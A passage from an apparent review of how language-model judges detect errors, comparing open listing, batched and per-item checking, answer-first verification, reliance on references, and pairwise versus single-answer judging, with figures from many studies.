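Grammar is partly a matter of taste, and ErrorBench's true counts come from one annotator, so some of GPT-5.4's extra errors may be real. The prompts said that the text had "exactly" a given number of errors, so the models may simply have been following instructions. The Gemini models often left out the corrected text, which makes their edit scores hard to interpret. Whatever the cause, a number in the prompt can strongly affect how many errors a model lists. Such hints occur in practice. In a 2024 contest on finding errors in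 clinical notes, each note had at most one error, and Yang points out that the organisers' GPT-4 prompt included this fact.

### Searching long documents for contradictions

Having to search for factual errors is a major reason judges miss them. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025) had financial experts insert one contradiction into each of 500 professional documents and used 375 of them as the test set. In one document, the text gives a town's free cash as $32,813,163, while the table beside it gives $38,813,163. Eleven models had to list every inconsistency they could find, quoting the conflicting passages and explaining the conflict. The researchers asked for a full list because a model limited to one answer might have reported a mistake that was already in the document instead of the inserted one.

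The best model, GPT-5, found 64% of the inserted contradictions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 61%. Claude Sonnet 4 found 39%, and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B found 6%. Results were generally worse on longer documents (a token is a word or part of a word):

| Type of document | Average length in tokens | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour statistics reports | 10,000 | 87% | 88% |
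| Reports on planned bond sales | 12,000 | 67% | 71% |
| Companies' quarterly reports | 63,000 | 73% | 61% |
| Non-fiction books | 109,000 | 52% | 45% |
| Municipal bond disclosures | 123,000 | 43% | 40% |

Each additional 10,000 tokens was associated with a fall of 2.6 percentage points for both models, after controlling for document type and error type. This is a correlation, and longer documents may also be harder in other ways.

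The output limit does not explain why the models missed contradictions, since they could write up to 20,000 tokens and none regularly used the full allowance. GPT-5 stopped after listing about three inconsistencies per document. But longer lists alone were not enough. Google's small open-weight model Gemma 3 27B listed almost five per document and found only 23% of the inserted contradictions.

The models also listed many problems that nobody had planted. Lovering and colleagues had people review GPT-5's unplanned flags on a sample of documents. For the document types in the table, about half of those flags were real inconsistencies. In 50 computational linguistics papers, 136 of 196 flags were real inconsistencies that the papers' authors had missed. Counting every unplanned flag as a false alarm would have badly underrated GPT-5. Selvam and Ghosh found the same problem when they reviewed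 their judges' apparent false positives.

People also disagreed about what counts as an inconsistency. When financial experts graded the flags independently, they agreed on only 59% of them and settled the rest by discussion. A judge that produces an open list has to decide what counts without any discussion, and its standard may differ from the reader's.

Inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Twenty-five of the linguistics papers contained a mistake that their authors had corrected in a later version, and GPT-5 found 12 of these mistakes. Analysts had also found real errors in a set of financial reports, mostly in long tables of figures, and the best models found only 7 to 11% of them.

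### Listing unsupported content in summaries

Judges still miss many errors when the text is short. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,405 short summaries paired with their source texts. Four models from 2024 had to list everything in each summary that the source did not support, describing each error in their own words. GPT-4o then compared these lists with human-made ones. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 67% of the errors, and 66% of the errors it listed were real (an F1 of 0.67).

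People also miss errors when they are asked to list whatever errors they find. The benchmark builds on an existing dataset in which annotators had explained what was wrong with each summary. A model then suggested further errors, and the researchers checked the suggestions by hand. This raised the number of known errors by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of the 500 summaries that the original annotators had judged consistent, 128 contained errors.

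The researchers also examined the models' mistakes by hand and found that the most common miss was a detail that was true but absent from the source. For example, a source might mention an asteroid without naming it, while the summary correctly calls it Ryugu. The researchers took errors of this kind that GPT-4o had missed and replaced the true details with false ones, such as the name of a different asteroid. GPT-4o then caught 88% of them. It had apparently been checking the summaries partly against its own knowledge, although the task was to check them against the source.

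In the two most common types of false alarm, the judge either failed to draw a conclusion that followed from the source or flagged the summary for leaving something out, even though it was told to check only what the summary contained. Checking each statement separately should largely prevent false alarms about omissions, because the judge receives only statements that the text makes. It does not prevent misses like the Ryugu one, because the judge knows just as much about asteroids either way.

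### Listing and checking on the same summaries

Peisakhovsky and colleagues also tested other procedures with the same models and summaries. In one, the model split the summary into small facts, checked each fact separately, described any errors, and merged duplicate descriptions. In another, the model first gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the summary was consistent with the source, and listed errors only if the answer was no. The table gives averages over the four models.

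| Arrangement | Errors found (recall) | Listed errors that were real (precision) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List errors, with no request to reason first | 41% | 61% | 0.46 |
| Reason step by step, then list errors | 57% | 64% | 0.60 |
| Split into facts and check each one | 48% | 66% | 0.55 |
| Give a yes-or-no verdict, then list errors | 42% | 76% | 0.54 |

Listing errors after reasoning beat splitting the text into facts and checking each one, but most of the difference came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which found 54% of the errors by listing and only 30% by splitting and checking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did somewhat better with listing, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B had nearly the same F1 scores with both methods. Splitting and checking did much better than listing without reasoning, so reasoning first mattered more than whether the model listed errors or checked facts.

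This experiment is close to a clean comparison of open listing with per-item checking, but the model wrote the facts that it later checked, so an error could be lost during the splitting or the merging. A clean test would give the per-item judge a complete list of statements prepared in advance and have another judge list errors in the same text. Neither Peisakhovsky and colleagues nor Lovering and colleagues did this.

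The yes-or-no step made the judges more cautious. They found fewer errors, but the errors they listed were more often real. The researchers also compared the yes-or-no verdict with one derived from the full list, where a single listed error failed the summary. The derived verdict caught more faulty summaries and had a higher F1, but it also raised more false alarms. They suggest that having to name every error makes the model read more thoroughly, although the same pattern would appear if listing only made the judge readier to flag errors.

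In a further test, the models listed errors in summaries that all contained some. Telling the models that errors were present barely changed the share of errors they found, from 57% to 58%, but lowered precision from 72% to 67%. This statement mainly added false alarms, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unaffected.

Older judges were even more cautious when they had to give one verdict on a whole response. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReaLMistake, a benchmark of 900 expert-labelled responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. Twelve models of the time had to explain their view of each response and say whether it contained an error.

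In one task, GPT-4 had to check whether evidence supported every part of a claim, and 63% of its responses were faulty. When the 2023 version of GPT-4 judged these responses, it caught only 7% of the faulty ones, although every response it flagged was faulty. Claude 3 Opus caught 39%, and human experts caught about 95%. Llama 2 70B caught 83%, but only 62% of its flags were right, which is no better than flagging responses at random.

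The wording of the prompt also affected how many errors the judges caught. Asking the judge to detect errors instead of asking whether the response was valid raised recall by an average of 17 percentage points across all 12 models. Putting "error" before "no error" in the list of options raised average recall by 16 or 27 points, depending on the wording. These changes had little effect on the strongest models, which most needed higher recall.

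### Finding and checking every claim in one call

A judge can also list every claim in a text with a verdict on each, instead of listing only the errors. The list shows which claims the judge checked, but the judge still has to find them all. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this as a faster replacement for an existing system, VeriScore. VeriScore goes through a response sentence by sentence, extracts the verifiable claims, runs a Google search for each, and checks them separately. A typical response of 14 sentences yields 23 claims and requires about 60 calls to models and the search engine. In the new version, a model receives the whole response and all the search results in a single call, and returns every claim labelled "supported" or "unsupported".

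The researchers first tried this with GPT-4o, giving it three worked examples. It missed 71% of the claims that VeriScore had extracted, and it returned no claims at all for about 29% of the responses. It labelled another 8% of the claims differently from VeriScore and 19% the same, so its labels matched VeriScore's on about 70% of the claims it did list. Most of the disagreement therefore came from claims that GPT-4o failed to list.

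They then trained a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on VeriScore's output. It missed 15% of the claims, labelled 18% differently, and agreed on 66%. Extracting and checking the claims took 9.5 seconds per response instead of 83. Training therefore fixed most of the problem of missed claims, and different labels became the larger source of disagreement. Some of the disagreement came from the evidence, because the new system searched for whole sentences and VeriScore searched for individual claims. When the trained model received VeriScore's search results, it missed 12% and labelled 16% differently.

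These figures measure agreement with VeriScore, not with human labels, and VeriScore makes mistakes too. In one case, it turned a statement that a rainforest's unpredictable weather can bring sudden rainstorms into the claim that navigating a rainforest can cause rainstorms, and marked that claim unsupported. The trained model extracted the right claim and marked it supported. But in a manual review of 21 responses, the trained model missed claims in 29%.

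### Checking a fixed list all at once or one item at a time

When someone else supplies the statements, the judge no longer has to search, and the remaining choice is how many statements to put in one call. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared checking statements in batches with checking them one at a time, using answers to medical and scientific questions. The statements were rubric criteria, which describe what a good answer should or should not do. For example, a criterion might be that the answer tells an unconscious person's carer to go to the hospital. Checking such a criterion differs from checking a factual claim against a source, but in both tasks the judge has to decide whether a given statement is true.

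The judges were the small Qwen 2.5 3B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B. Each judged answers by two models in two subjects, for eight settings. The correct verdicts came from a majority vote of three stronger models, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those models, not with people.

Batching lowered accuracy in seven of the eight settings. It also made the judges less consistent. In seven settings, their verdicts agreed less often across five repeats of the same call.

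Batching also made the small judge more lenient, so it missed more of the answers' failings but wrongly faulted them less often. This happened at every position in the list, but the shift was much larger for early and middle items than for items near the end. The researchers do not explain why. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. The small judge's written explanations also supported its verdicts less often when it judged the whole list at once.

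A lenient judge is less useful for ranking answers, because it gives more of them the same score. On scientific questions, the small judge gave identical scores to 33% of pairs of answers from one model when it checked criteria separately, and to 57% when it checked them together. For the other model's answers, the share rose from 26% to 64%. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the share stayed at about 33% for one model's answers and rose from 29% to 36% for the other's. Models trained on scores from checking criteria together outperformed those trained on scores from separate checks in only 6 of 16 comparisons.

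Some of the lost accuracy may come from the more lenient threshold alone, even if the judge discriminates as well as before. But the small judge's repeated calls agreed less often and its explanations were weaker, which suggests that it also had more trouble distinguishing the criteria.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which used human labels and newer judges, found less difference. The study used 1,021 texts, including chemistry answers, essays, health advice and dialogues, which required 5,003 verdicts in total. The three main judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, their developers' faster and cheaper models. Each judge gave every verdict twice, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with a single call for each text's whole rubric.

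The main aim was to compare these judges with two "decision models", Jev and Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. Their verdicts stayed fixed, so both arrangements can be compared against them. The table shows how often an LLM judge's accuracy differed significantly from a decision model's, out of 27 comparisons with each.

| | One criterion per call | Whole rubric per call |
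|---|---|---|
| LLM judge more accurate than Jev | 4 | 3 |
| LLM judge less accurate than Jev | 4 | 4 |
| LLM judge more accurate than Decider | 5 | 6 |
| LLM judge less accurate than Decider | 8 | 8 |

The LLM judges' standing barely changed, so batching probably had no large overall effect on their accuracy. The evidence is indirect, because small gains and losses could leave these counts unchanged. The two sets of runs were also eight days apart, and the developers could have updated the models in between.

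Zhang and colleagues also found that batching affected the stronger of their two judges less. Both findings apply to fairly short lists. Rao and Callison-Burch's texts had about five criteria each on average and at most about ten, so their results do not show what happens when a judge checks 50 claims from a long report in one call.

Batching cut the number of calls by 80%, from 5,003 to 1,021, but cut the cost by only 45% for Luna, 44% for Gemini and 19% for DeepSeek. Most of the cost comes from what the judge writes, including its reasoning, and it still has to write about every criterion. DeepSeek's smaller saving may be partly because the service that handled its calls sent the two sets of runs to different mixes of providers. Developers also discount repeated calls that begin with the same instructions, which lowered the price of separate calls for Luna and DeepSeek.

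Luna wrote about half as much reasoning when it received the whole rubric, and the other two judges wrote about a third less. Some of this reduction probably arose because the judge reads and thinks about the text once instead of five times. But each criterion also received less reasoning, which could matter more on harder checks.

Batching can also lose several verdicts at once. DeepSeek lost 24 verdicts when five whole-rubric calls failed, and two more to faults in otherwise readable replies. With separate calls, it lost nine verdicts to nine failed calls. These are small numbers out of 5,003, but if a pipeline treats a missing verdict as acceptance, each failed batch could cause it to miss several errors.

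### What the judge writes with its verdict

Even when a judge checks each statement separately, the format of its reply can change its errors. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a judge should explain its verdict beforehand, afterward, or not at all. In five of the eight settings, accuracy was highest when the judge gave its verdict before explaining it. In seven, the explanation matched the verdict better when it came after the verdict than when it came before.

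This seems to conflict with the benefit of reasoning before listing errors. One possible reason, which the researchers suggest for weaker judges, is that a mistaken explanation can lead to a mistaken verdict. The tasks also differ. A judge that lists errors has to search the text for them, and reasoning gives it room to do so, while a judge with one criterion is told what to look for.

Putting the verdict first also made the judges more lenient. They recognised more of the answers' strengths but fewer of their failings. This order could therefore be worse for a pipeline designed mainly to avoid misses, even if overall accuracy improves. Leaving out the explanation gave the most repeatable verdicts, but not the most accurate overall.

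Asking for a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a true-or-false verdict lowered accuracy for GPT-OSS-20B in all four of its settings, but raised it for the small judge in three of its four. Ratings were also more stable than verdicts across repeated calls in seven of the eight settings.

The two formats are hard to compare directly because the scoring penalizes small changes in ratings less than changes between "true" and "false". A judge that gives a 7 and then a 6 is scored at 90% agreement, but one that answers "true" and then "false" is scored at zero, even if the case was equally close. Some of the added stability of ratings may therefore come from the scoring.

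Ratings were useful for ranking answers because they reduced the share of tied scores in all eight settings and produced the better-trained model in 10 of 16 comparisons. A pipeline that has to accept or flag each claim still needs a cut-off on the scale, and moving the cut-off to reduce misses again increases false alarms.

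## Does a judge err less if it finds its own answer before seeing the claim?

A judge given one specific statement to check doesn't have to search for errors, but the statement can influence what the judge finds. A judge that has read a figure in the claim may look for that figure in the source instead of working out what the source reports. Answer-first checking is meant to prevent this by withholding the claim until the judge has found its own answer.

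### One number checked in two ways

Suppose a report states that a clinical trial enrolled 412 patients, but according to the trial's published paper, the investigators screened 412 and enrolled 388.

When the judge compares the claim directly with the source, it finds "412 patients" in a passage about recruitment and may confirm the claim even though 412 is the number screened. This error is hard for a reader to spot because the judge can cite a real page with the same number on it.

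An answer-first judge gets only the paper and the question "How many patients did the trial enrol?" Nothing in the question points to 412, so the judge has to work out which of the two numbers is the answer. It answers 388, which does not match the claim.

### Approving errors in data the model can read

Direct comparison can fail badly even on simple facts. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) put 39 deliberate errors into a table of data that a person had extracted from 10 documents about health and urban planning. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, to compare the table carefully with the documents, and it caught 2 of the errors.

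The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates, three of four random sentences, and the wrong type of policy objective for all seven documents where the researchers had changed it. Swaps between columns and between documents put the wrong content in 40 cells. The model flagged none of them and cited page numbers to support the wrong content.

The swapped columns resemble the 412 case because the text did come from the document, but under a different heading. That overlap cannot explain why the model approved entries taken from other documents. It probably made no real comparison for those.

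The same model had earlier extracted data from the same 10 documents under two different sets of instructions, and it got every publication date right both times. So it could read the dates, but it approved wrong ones when the table supplied them. Asking the model for each date first and then comparing its answer with the table would probably have caught most of these errors.

The same approach would have worked poorly on the more complex entries, such as a policy's strengths and weaknesses. For these, the model extracted only 26 relevant passages with one set of instructions and 47 with the other, while the human reviewer extracted 206. An answer-first check would have flagged many correct entries because the model had missed them.

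The study did not test answer-first checking, and its direct comparison was demanding. The model received five documents at a time along with their part of the table, and the researchers chose not to refine their prompts.

### The gap between answering and accepting

The generator-validator gap is the difference between what a model answers and what it accepts as correct. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured it in small open-weight models of two to three billion parameters. Google's Gemma 2 2B, for example, gives "fruit" as the most likely next word after "Olives are a kind of", but answers No when asked whether olives are fruit.

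For each question and possible answer, the researchers computed two scores:

generator score = log[p(answer) / (1 − p(answer))]

validator score = log[p(Yes) / p(No)]

Here p(answer) is the probability that the model begins its reply with that answer when the question is open. The other two are the probabilities of its replies when asked whether the answer is correct. If a model were fully consistent, the two scores would have a correlation of 1.

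For questions about categories, such as what kind of thing an olive is, Gemma's likelihood of giving an answer had a correlation of 0.76 with how readily it would accept that answer. Much of that correlation came from both scores being higher for right answers than for wrong ones. It was 0.55 among right answers alone and 0.45 among wrong answers alone. For correct answers to trivia questions, it was only 0.19.

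A gap between what a model accepts and what it generates is not always a contradiction. Gemma accepts that a poodle is a mammal but is unlikely to complete "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". "Dog" is equally correct and more natural. A judge that finds its own answer first could answer "dog" and then wrongly reject "mammal".

The gap also doesn't show which of the two replies is right. Answering first helps if the model's open answers are more accurate than its verdicts, as they were for the publication dates.

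### Does hiding the claim help?

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test. Llama 65B, an older Meta model, drafted an answer, wrote questions to check the draft, answered them and then revised the draft. It had no source document, so it checked the draft against its own memory.

In one version, the model could see the draft while it answered its questions. In another, it answered each question in a separate call without the draft.

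| Task and measure | Draft without checking | Draft in view | Draft hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of people by profession and birthplace, precision | 17% | 29% | 32% |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories, precision | 12% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with several answers, F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Biographies, factual accuracy score out of 100 | 55.9 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

Hiding the draft improved results on all four tasks, but the separate calls also kept the model from seeing its other answers. On the two list tasks, the researchers also tested a version that hid the draft but answered all the questions together. It reached 36% on the first task and 21% on the second, so hiding the draft probably accounts for most of the improvement on lists.

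The revised lists were more precise, but they lost about a third of the drafts' correct names on the first task. The drafts averaged 0.59 correct and 2.95 wrong names per question. The revised lists averaged 0.41 correct and 0.98 wrong names when the draft was visible, and 0.38 correct and 0.68 wrong when the intermediate version hid it. Hiding the draft removed more wrong names with almost no further loss of correct ones. The task had only 56 questions, so these differences come from a small sample.

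The form of the question also mattered, but only when the model could not see the draft. In that case, open questions gave a precision of 22% on the Wikipedia lists and yes-or-no questions gave 19%. When the model could see the draft, both gave 15%.

Newer models also benefit from a separate first step. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) had models judge about 1,300 attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on websites and computers. Such tasks rarely have a single answer, so the judge first saw only the instructions and the opening screenshot, and described how people normally do the task. It then received the full record of the agent's actions and judged it using that description. The researchers call this self-grounded verification.

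In one task, the agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It stopped before the checkout and never compared prices. The ordinary judge approved the attempt, while the judge that had first described the task rejected it because of the missing price comparison.

The table shows the change for five of the judges. H is the share of failed attempts that the judge caught, and F is the share of successful attempts that it rejected. Discrimination is measured by d' and leaning by c, where a positive c means the judge is more ready to accept. Both are calculated from the published rates.

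| Judge | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% → 87% | 14% → 15% | 1.85 → 2.16 | 0.15 → −0.04 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 78% | 10% → 13% | 1.64 → 1.90 | 0.46 → 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% → 76% | 6% → 12% | 1.68 → 1.88 | 0.71 → 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% → 51% | 4% → 10% | 1.34 → 1.31 | 1.08 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3-235B | 51% → 70% | 7% → 11% | 1.50 → 1.75 | 0.73 → 0.35 |

All five judges became stricter. Four also became somewhat better at telling failures from successes. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Lite, which caught more failures only because it became stricter.

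Some of the added rejections may be sound. The automatic scoring counted an agent as successful if it bought the first product in the results and that product happened to be the cheapest, whereas the stricter judges required evidence that the agent had checked. Other rejections were clear mistakes. In one task, the user would have accepted either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the judge required the cheapest option across both states. The agent had already succeeded, but after the rejection it resumed searching and ran out of steps.

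In a further experiment on the web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 47% of failures with the ordinary prompt. Asking it to describe the normal procedure in the same prompt as the agent's record raised this to only 49%. Asking for the description in an earlier call, without the record, raised it to 67%, and a prompt written specially for that call raised it to 71%. Andrade and colleagues suggest that a model that can already see the agent's work tends to describe a procedure that fits that work. An instruction to "answer first" may therefore do little if the claim is already in the prompt.

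### The errors that answering first adds

A judge that finds its own answer first can misread the source. In the trial example, it might answer 194, the size of one treatment group, and so flag a correct claim of 388. If it answers 412, it confirms the wrong claim of 412, as it might have by comparing the claim directly with the source.

The checking question can also fail to match the claim. "How many patients took part?" might mean those screened, those enrolled or those who finished. Dhuliawala and colleagues unintentionally give an example when they illustrate how their method should detect an inconsistency. Their draft mentions the United States' annexation of Texas in 1845, but the checking question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. Both dates are right because they belong to different events, so a judge that flagged the mismatch would raise a false alarm.

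The comparison can fail even when the question is good and the answer is correct. A program that requires identical text will treat 388 and "nearly 400", or 1.5 g and 1,500 mg, as mismatches. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) handles pairs such as 1/2 and 0.5 by sending mismatched or ambiguous cases to a language model. People checked 100 of that model's verdicts by hand and agreed with more than 95% of them. Rechecking mismatches can remove false alarms, but it cannot catch errors that the first comparison accepted.

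The rules for what counts as a match also affect the balance of errors. The judge prompt in *StudyBench* (2026), which covers physics and astronomy problems, allows unit conversion and reasonable rounding. The prompt in *VerifyBench* (2025), for mathematics problems, tells the judge to ignore details including units and approximation. Taken literally, that rule would let a judge accept 5 grams where the reference has 5 milligrams. The right tolerance depends on the quantity. When scoring data from clinical trials, *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) required counts to match exactly but allowed percentages to differ by one point.

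A simple calculation shows which errors to expect. Suppose that the judge's own answer is right with probability a, that each question has one right answer, and that the comparison is perfect. The judge then flags a correct claim whenever its own answer is wrong. It misses a wrong claim only if its own answer is wrong in the same way. If s is the chance that a wrong answer from the judge matches the wrong claim, then:

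false-alarm rate = 1 − a

miss rate = s(1 − a)

If a judge answers 95% of questions correctly and checks 2,000 claims, 100 of them wrong, it raises 95 false alarms. The number of wrong claims it misses depends on s, the chance that the judge's answer, when wrong, matches the wrong claim. On average it misses 0.5 wrong claims if s is 0.1, and four if s is 0.8. In practice it would miss more, because claims are often wrong where the source is confusing, and the judge is more likely to misread those passages too. Even so, answer-first checking can produce as many false alarms as real catches, even when the judge reads well.

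EviSearch fills in tables of evidence from published prostate cancer trials. A verifier reads the page cited for each value and must work out its own answer before comparing the two, since a number on the page may answer a different question from the one in the table. In one version, the system kept a value only if the verifier's answer matched it. This rule removed values from 2.1% of all cells, and 53% of the removed values were correct. Across the whole table, the verifier's readings corrected 0.26% of cells and introduced errors in 0.34%. Sometimes the verifier failed to find a value that was there, and the system deleted the value for that reason.

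In the final version, a mismatch no longer deletes a value automatically. Another component takes the verifier's reading into account, and any admitted value that the verifier could not reproduce goes to a human reviewer. With this change, the readings corrected 0.38% of cells but still introduced errors into 0.34%.

Ahuja and colleagues did not test a verifier that compared the value with the page directly, so their results show the harm from false mismatches but not whether answering first was better. Their verifier receives the value and the page together, and only an instruction makes it answer first. The experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash suggests this is a weak safeguard. EviSearch has a stricter safeguard for the component that settles disagreements between its two extraction agents, which receives the agents' values only after it has extracted its own.

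### When the judge repeats the mistake

Answering first offers little protection if the judge misreads the source in the same way as the model that wrote the claim. In EviSearch, the extraction agents and the verifier run on the same model, Qwen3.6-27B. The verifier reproduced 98.9% of the values in the table, but the table's accuracy was 91.7%. Many of the lost points came from cells that the agents disagreed about or wrongly left blank. But the published figures imply that entries lost about 5% of the available points even where both agents gave the same value and the verifier reproduced it.

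Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, studied this kind of agreement in 10 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model produced something to a specification, then judged whether its own output met it. For example, a model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then try to answer the rewritten question. The tests covered 491 concepts, and how often the models agreed with themselves varied widely.

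The researchers then looked at medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for the models' scores on medical exam questions. Within a single model, however, self-agreement on a concept did not predict whether the model would make mistakes on that concept. With only 10 models, the link could have other causes, such as a general tendency to say Yes, which raises self-agreement without any real checking.

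Training a model to agree with itself does not necessarily make it a better judge. Rodriguez and colleagues trained models to accept an answer more readily the more likely they were to give it themselves. On trivia questions, this raised the correlation between the two from 0.19 to 0.57 for Gemma, but the model went from accepting 64% of correct answers to accepting 40%.

Answering first is safest for short facts with one right answer, such as a date or a count, when the judge reads them reliably and is unlikely to share the writer's mistakes. Using a different model as the judge may make shared mistakes less likely, but only if its errors differ from the writer's. For open-ended claims, or facts scattered through a long document, the judge's own answer may be less reliable than the claim it is meant to check.

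### When the judge overrides the reference

Both methods assume that the judge relies on the source, but a judge may rely on what it already knows instead. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. For a question about a goalkeeper, they might replace Gianluigi Buffon with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or with someone who never played football. The judge was now supposed to accept candidates that matched the new reference and reject those that matched the original.

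The table shows accuracy on science questions before and after the change. Half of the candidates matched the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%.

| Judge | Unrelated replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
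| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

The most common failure was rejecting a candidate that matched the new reference, which is a false alarm by the rules of the task. Llama scored 36.2%, so it must also have accepted many candidates that contradicted the reference.

The judges could do the task when the reference did not conflict with what they believed. When the researchers chose replacements that matched a judge's own wrong beliefs, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. Accuracy also fell less for facts that change quickly, about which the judges probably had weaker beliefs.

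Larger models were not consistently more faithful to the reference. The two judges in the table that reason before answering, GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3, did much better than the others. But prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step had mixed effects. On the science questions, the drop shrank from 22.0 to 17.8 points for plausible replacements but grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points for unrelated ones. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced the drop for unrelated replacements only to 34.1 points. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) also found that explaining how to use a reference helps more than just supplying one, though its judges chose between two answers.

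These results matter at two steps of answer-first checking. When finding the answer, the judge may rely on what it learned in training instead of the source, especially if the subject is well known. If a language model also compares the answer with the claim, it may reject a matching claim because it conflicts with what the model learned in training. Using a program to compare numbers or dates removes the second problem but not the first.

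A judge can be right to override the reference, since references contain mistakes too. Ahuja and colleagues found that 0.8% of their clinicians' reference values contradicted the pages cited for them. But if a judge returns only "correct" or "incorrect", readers can't tell whether it followed the reference or its own memory.

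## Does comparing two answers produce different errors from judging one?

In pairwise judging, the judge gets two answers to the same question and chooses the better one. In pointwise judging, it gets one answer and returns a verdict or a score.

When a judge compares two answers and picks the wrong one, it makes a miss and a false alarm at once, because it accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one. A judge that must pick one answer cannot be biased towards flagging or accepting, but it can be biased towards whichever answer comes first or second.

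### Why a comparison can be easier

Two answers to the same question usually differ in only a few places, and an error is often in one of those places. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, give an example from a mathematics contest. The task was to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, with rotations counted as different. One solution reached 8 and the other 56. The first fixed the 7 in one place and did not multiply by the seven positions it could take. This error is easy to overlook when reading the first solution alone, but the second solution includes the missing factor. Five judges compared the solutions, each on an assigned aspect such as domain knowledge or edge cases. Four preferred the correct answer, 56, and the fifth, which checked units, found no difference.

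Across mathematics, exam and chess problems, the majority of the five judges preferred the correct solution in 78 to 92% of pairs that contained one correct and one wrong solution. These figures are not comparable with the accuracy of single verdicts. In signal detection theory, a judge with a neutral threshold is right on a share Φ(d'/2) of single verdicts, where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the bell curve into a share. If its impressions of the two answers are independent, the same judge picks the correct answer from a pair with probability Φ(d'/√2). With the d' of 2.49 from the invented example above, that is 89% for single verdicts and 96% for pairs. The judge scores higher on pairs because it has two pieces of evidence and a guarantee that exactly one answer is right, not because it is better at recognising errors.

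Comparing two answers can also help, because whatever affects both equally cancels out. For example, a hard question may make every answer to it look doubtful, which affects the score each answer gets on its own but not the choice between them.

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models rate their own solutions from 1 to 10, either one at a time or in pairs, and then submit the best-rated one. Single ratings often bunched at the top of the scale. On one programming problem, 12 of 16 programs got 10 out of 10, and the model submitted one that was too slow for large inputs. Paired ratings led it to submit a faster, correct program. On one set of contest problems, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B solved 66% with single ratings and 73% with paired ones. Pairing used up to three times as many rating calls in some tests, but it also did better when both methods used 64 calls in total.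 In that comparison, a small Qwen model averaged about 45% on programming problems with paired ratings and 33% with single ones.

Guan and Du also asked judges five times which solution was better, without assigning aspects to compare. In nine of ten settings, this did worse than having judges approve or reject each solution separately on five assigned aspects. Comparing the solutions on the assigned aspects did better than both methods.

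### When both answers are wrong

Suppose one answer says that WNBA attendance rose 35%, another says 40%, and the source says 48%. A judge that must choose between the two answers will pick a wrong one.

Some prompts give the judge no way to report that both answers are wrong. One in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) allows only the verdicts A and B. If both answers contain inaccurate information, the judge must select the one that arrives at the correct response, but the prompt has no instruction for when neither does. Adding a "tie" option does not solve this, because a tie can mean that both answers are right or that both are wrong.

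On hard problems, the candidate solutions are often all wrong. When Guan and Du drew 16 solutions from GPT-5.2 for each problem in a set from the Harvard-MIT contest, 57% of the problems had no correct solution among the 16, but the knockout tournament still returned a winner for each of them.

Judges also rarely use the tie option. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four open-weight judges pairs of answers that followed the formatting instructions equally well. The judges declared a tie in 2 to 7% of side-by-side comparisons, but gave the two answers identical scores in 85 to 93% of cases when they scored them separately.

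### When style outweighs correctness

A comparison draws attention to every difference between the answers, including irrelevant ones. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested both formats on ordinary pairs of answers and on 319 adversarial pairs. In each adversarial pair, one answer followed the instruction, and the other looked better but didn't follow it. The table shows how often four of the judges agreed with the human label.

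| Judge | Adversarial, single-answer | Adversarial, side-by-side | Ordinary, single-answer | Ordinary, side-by-side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
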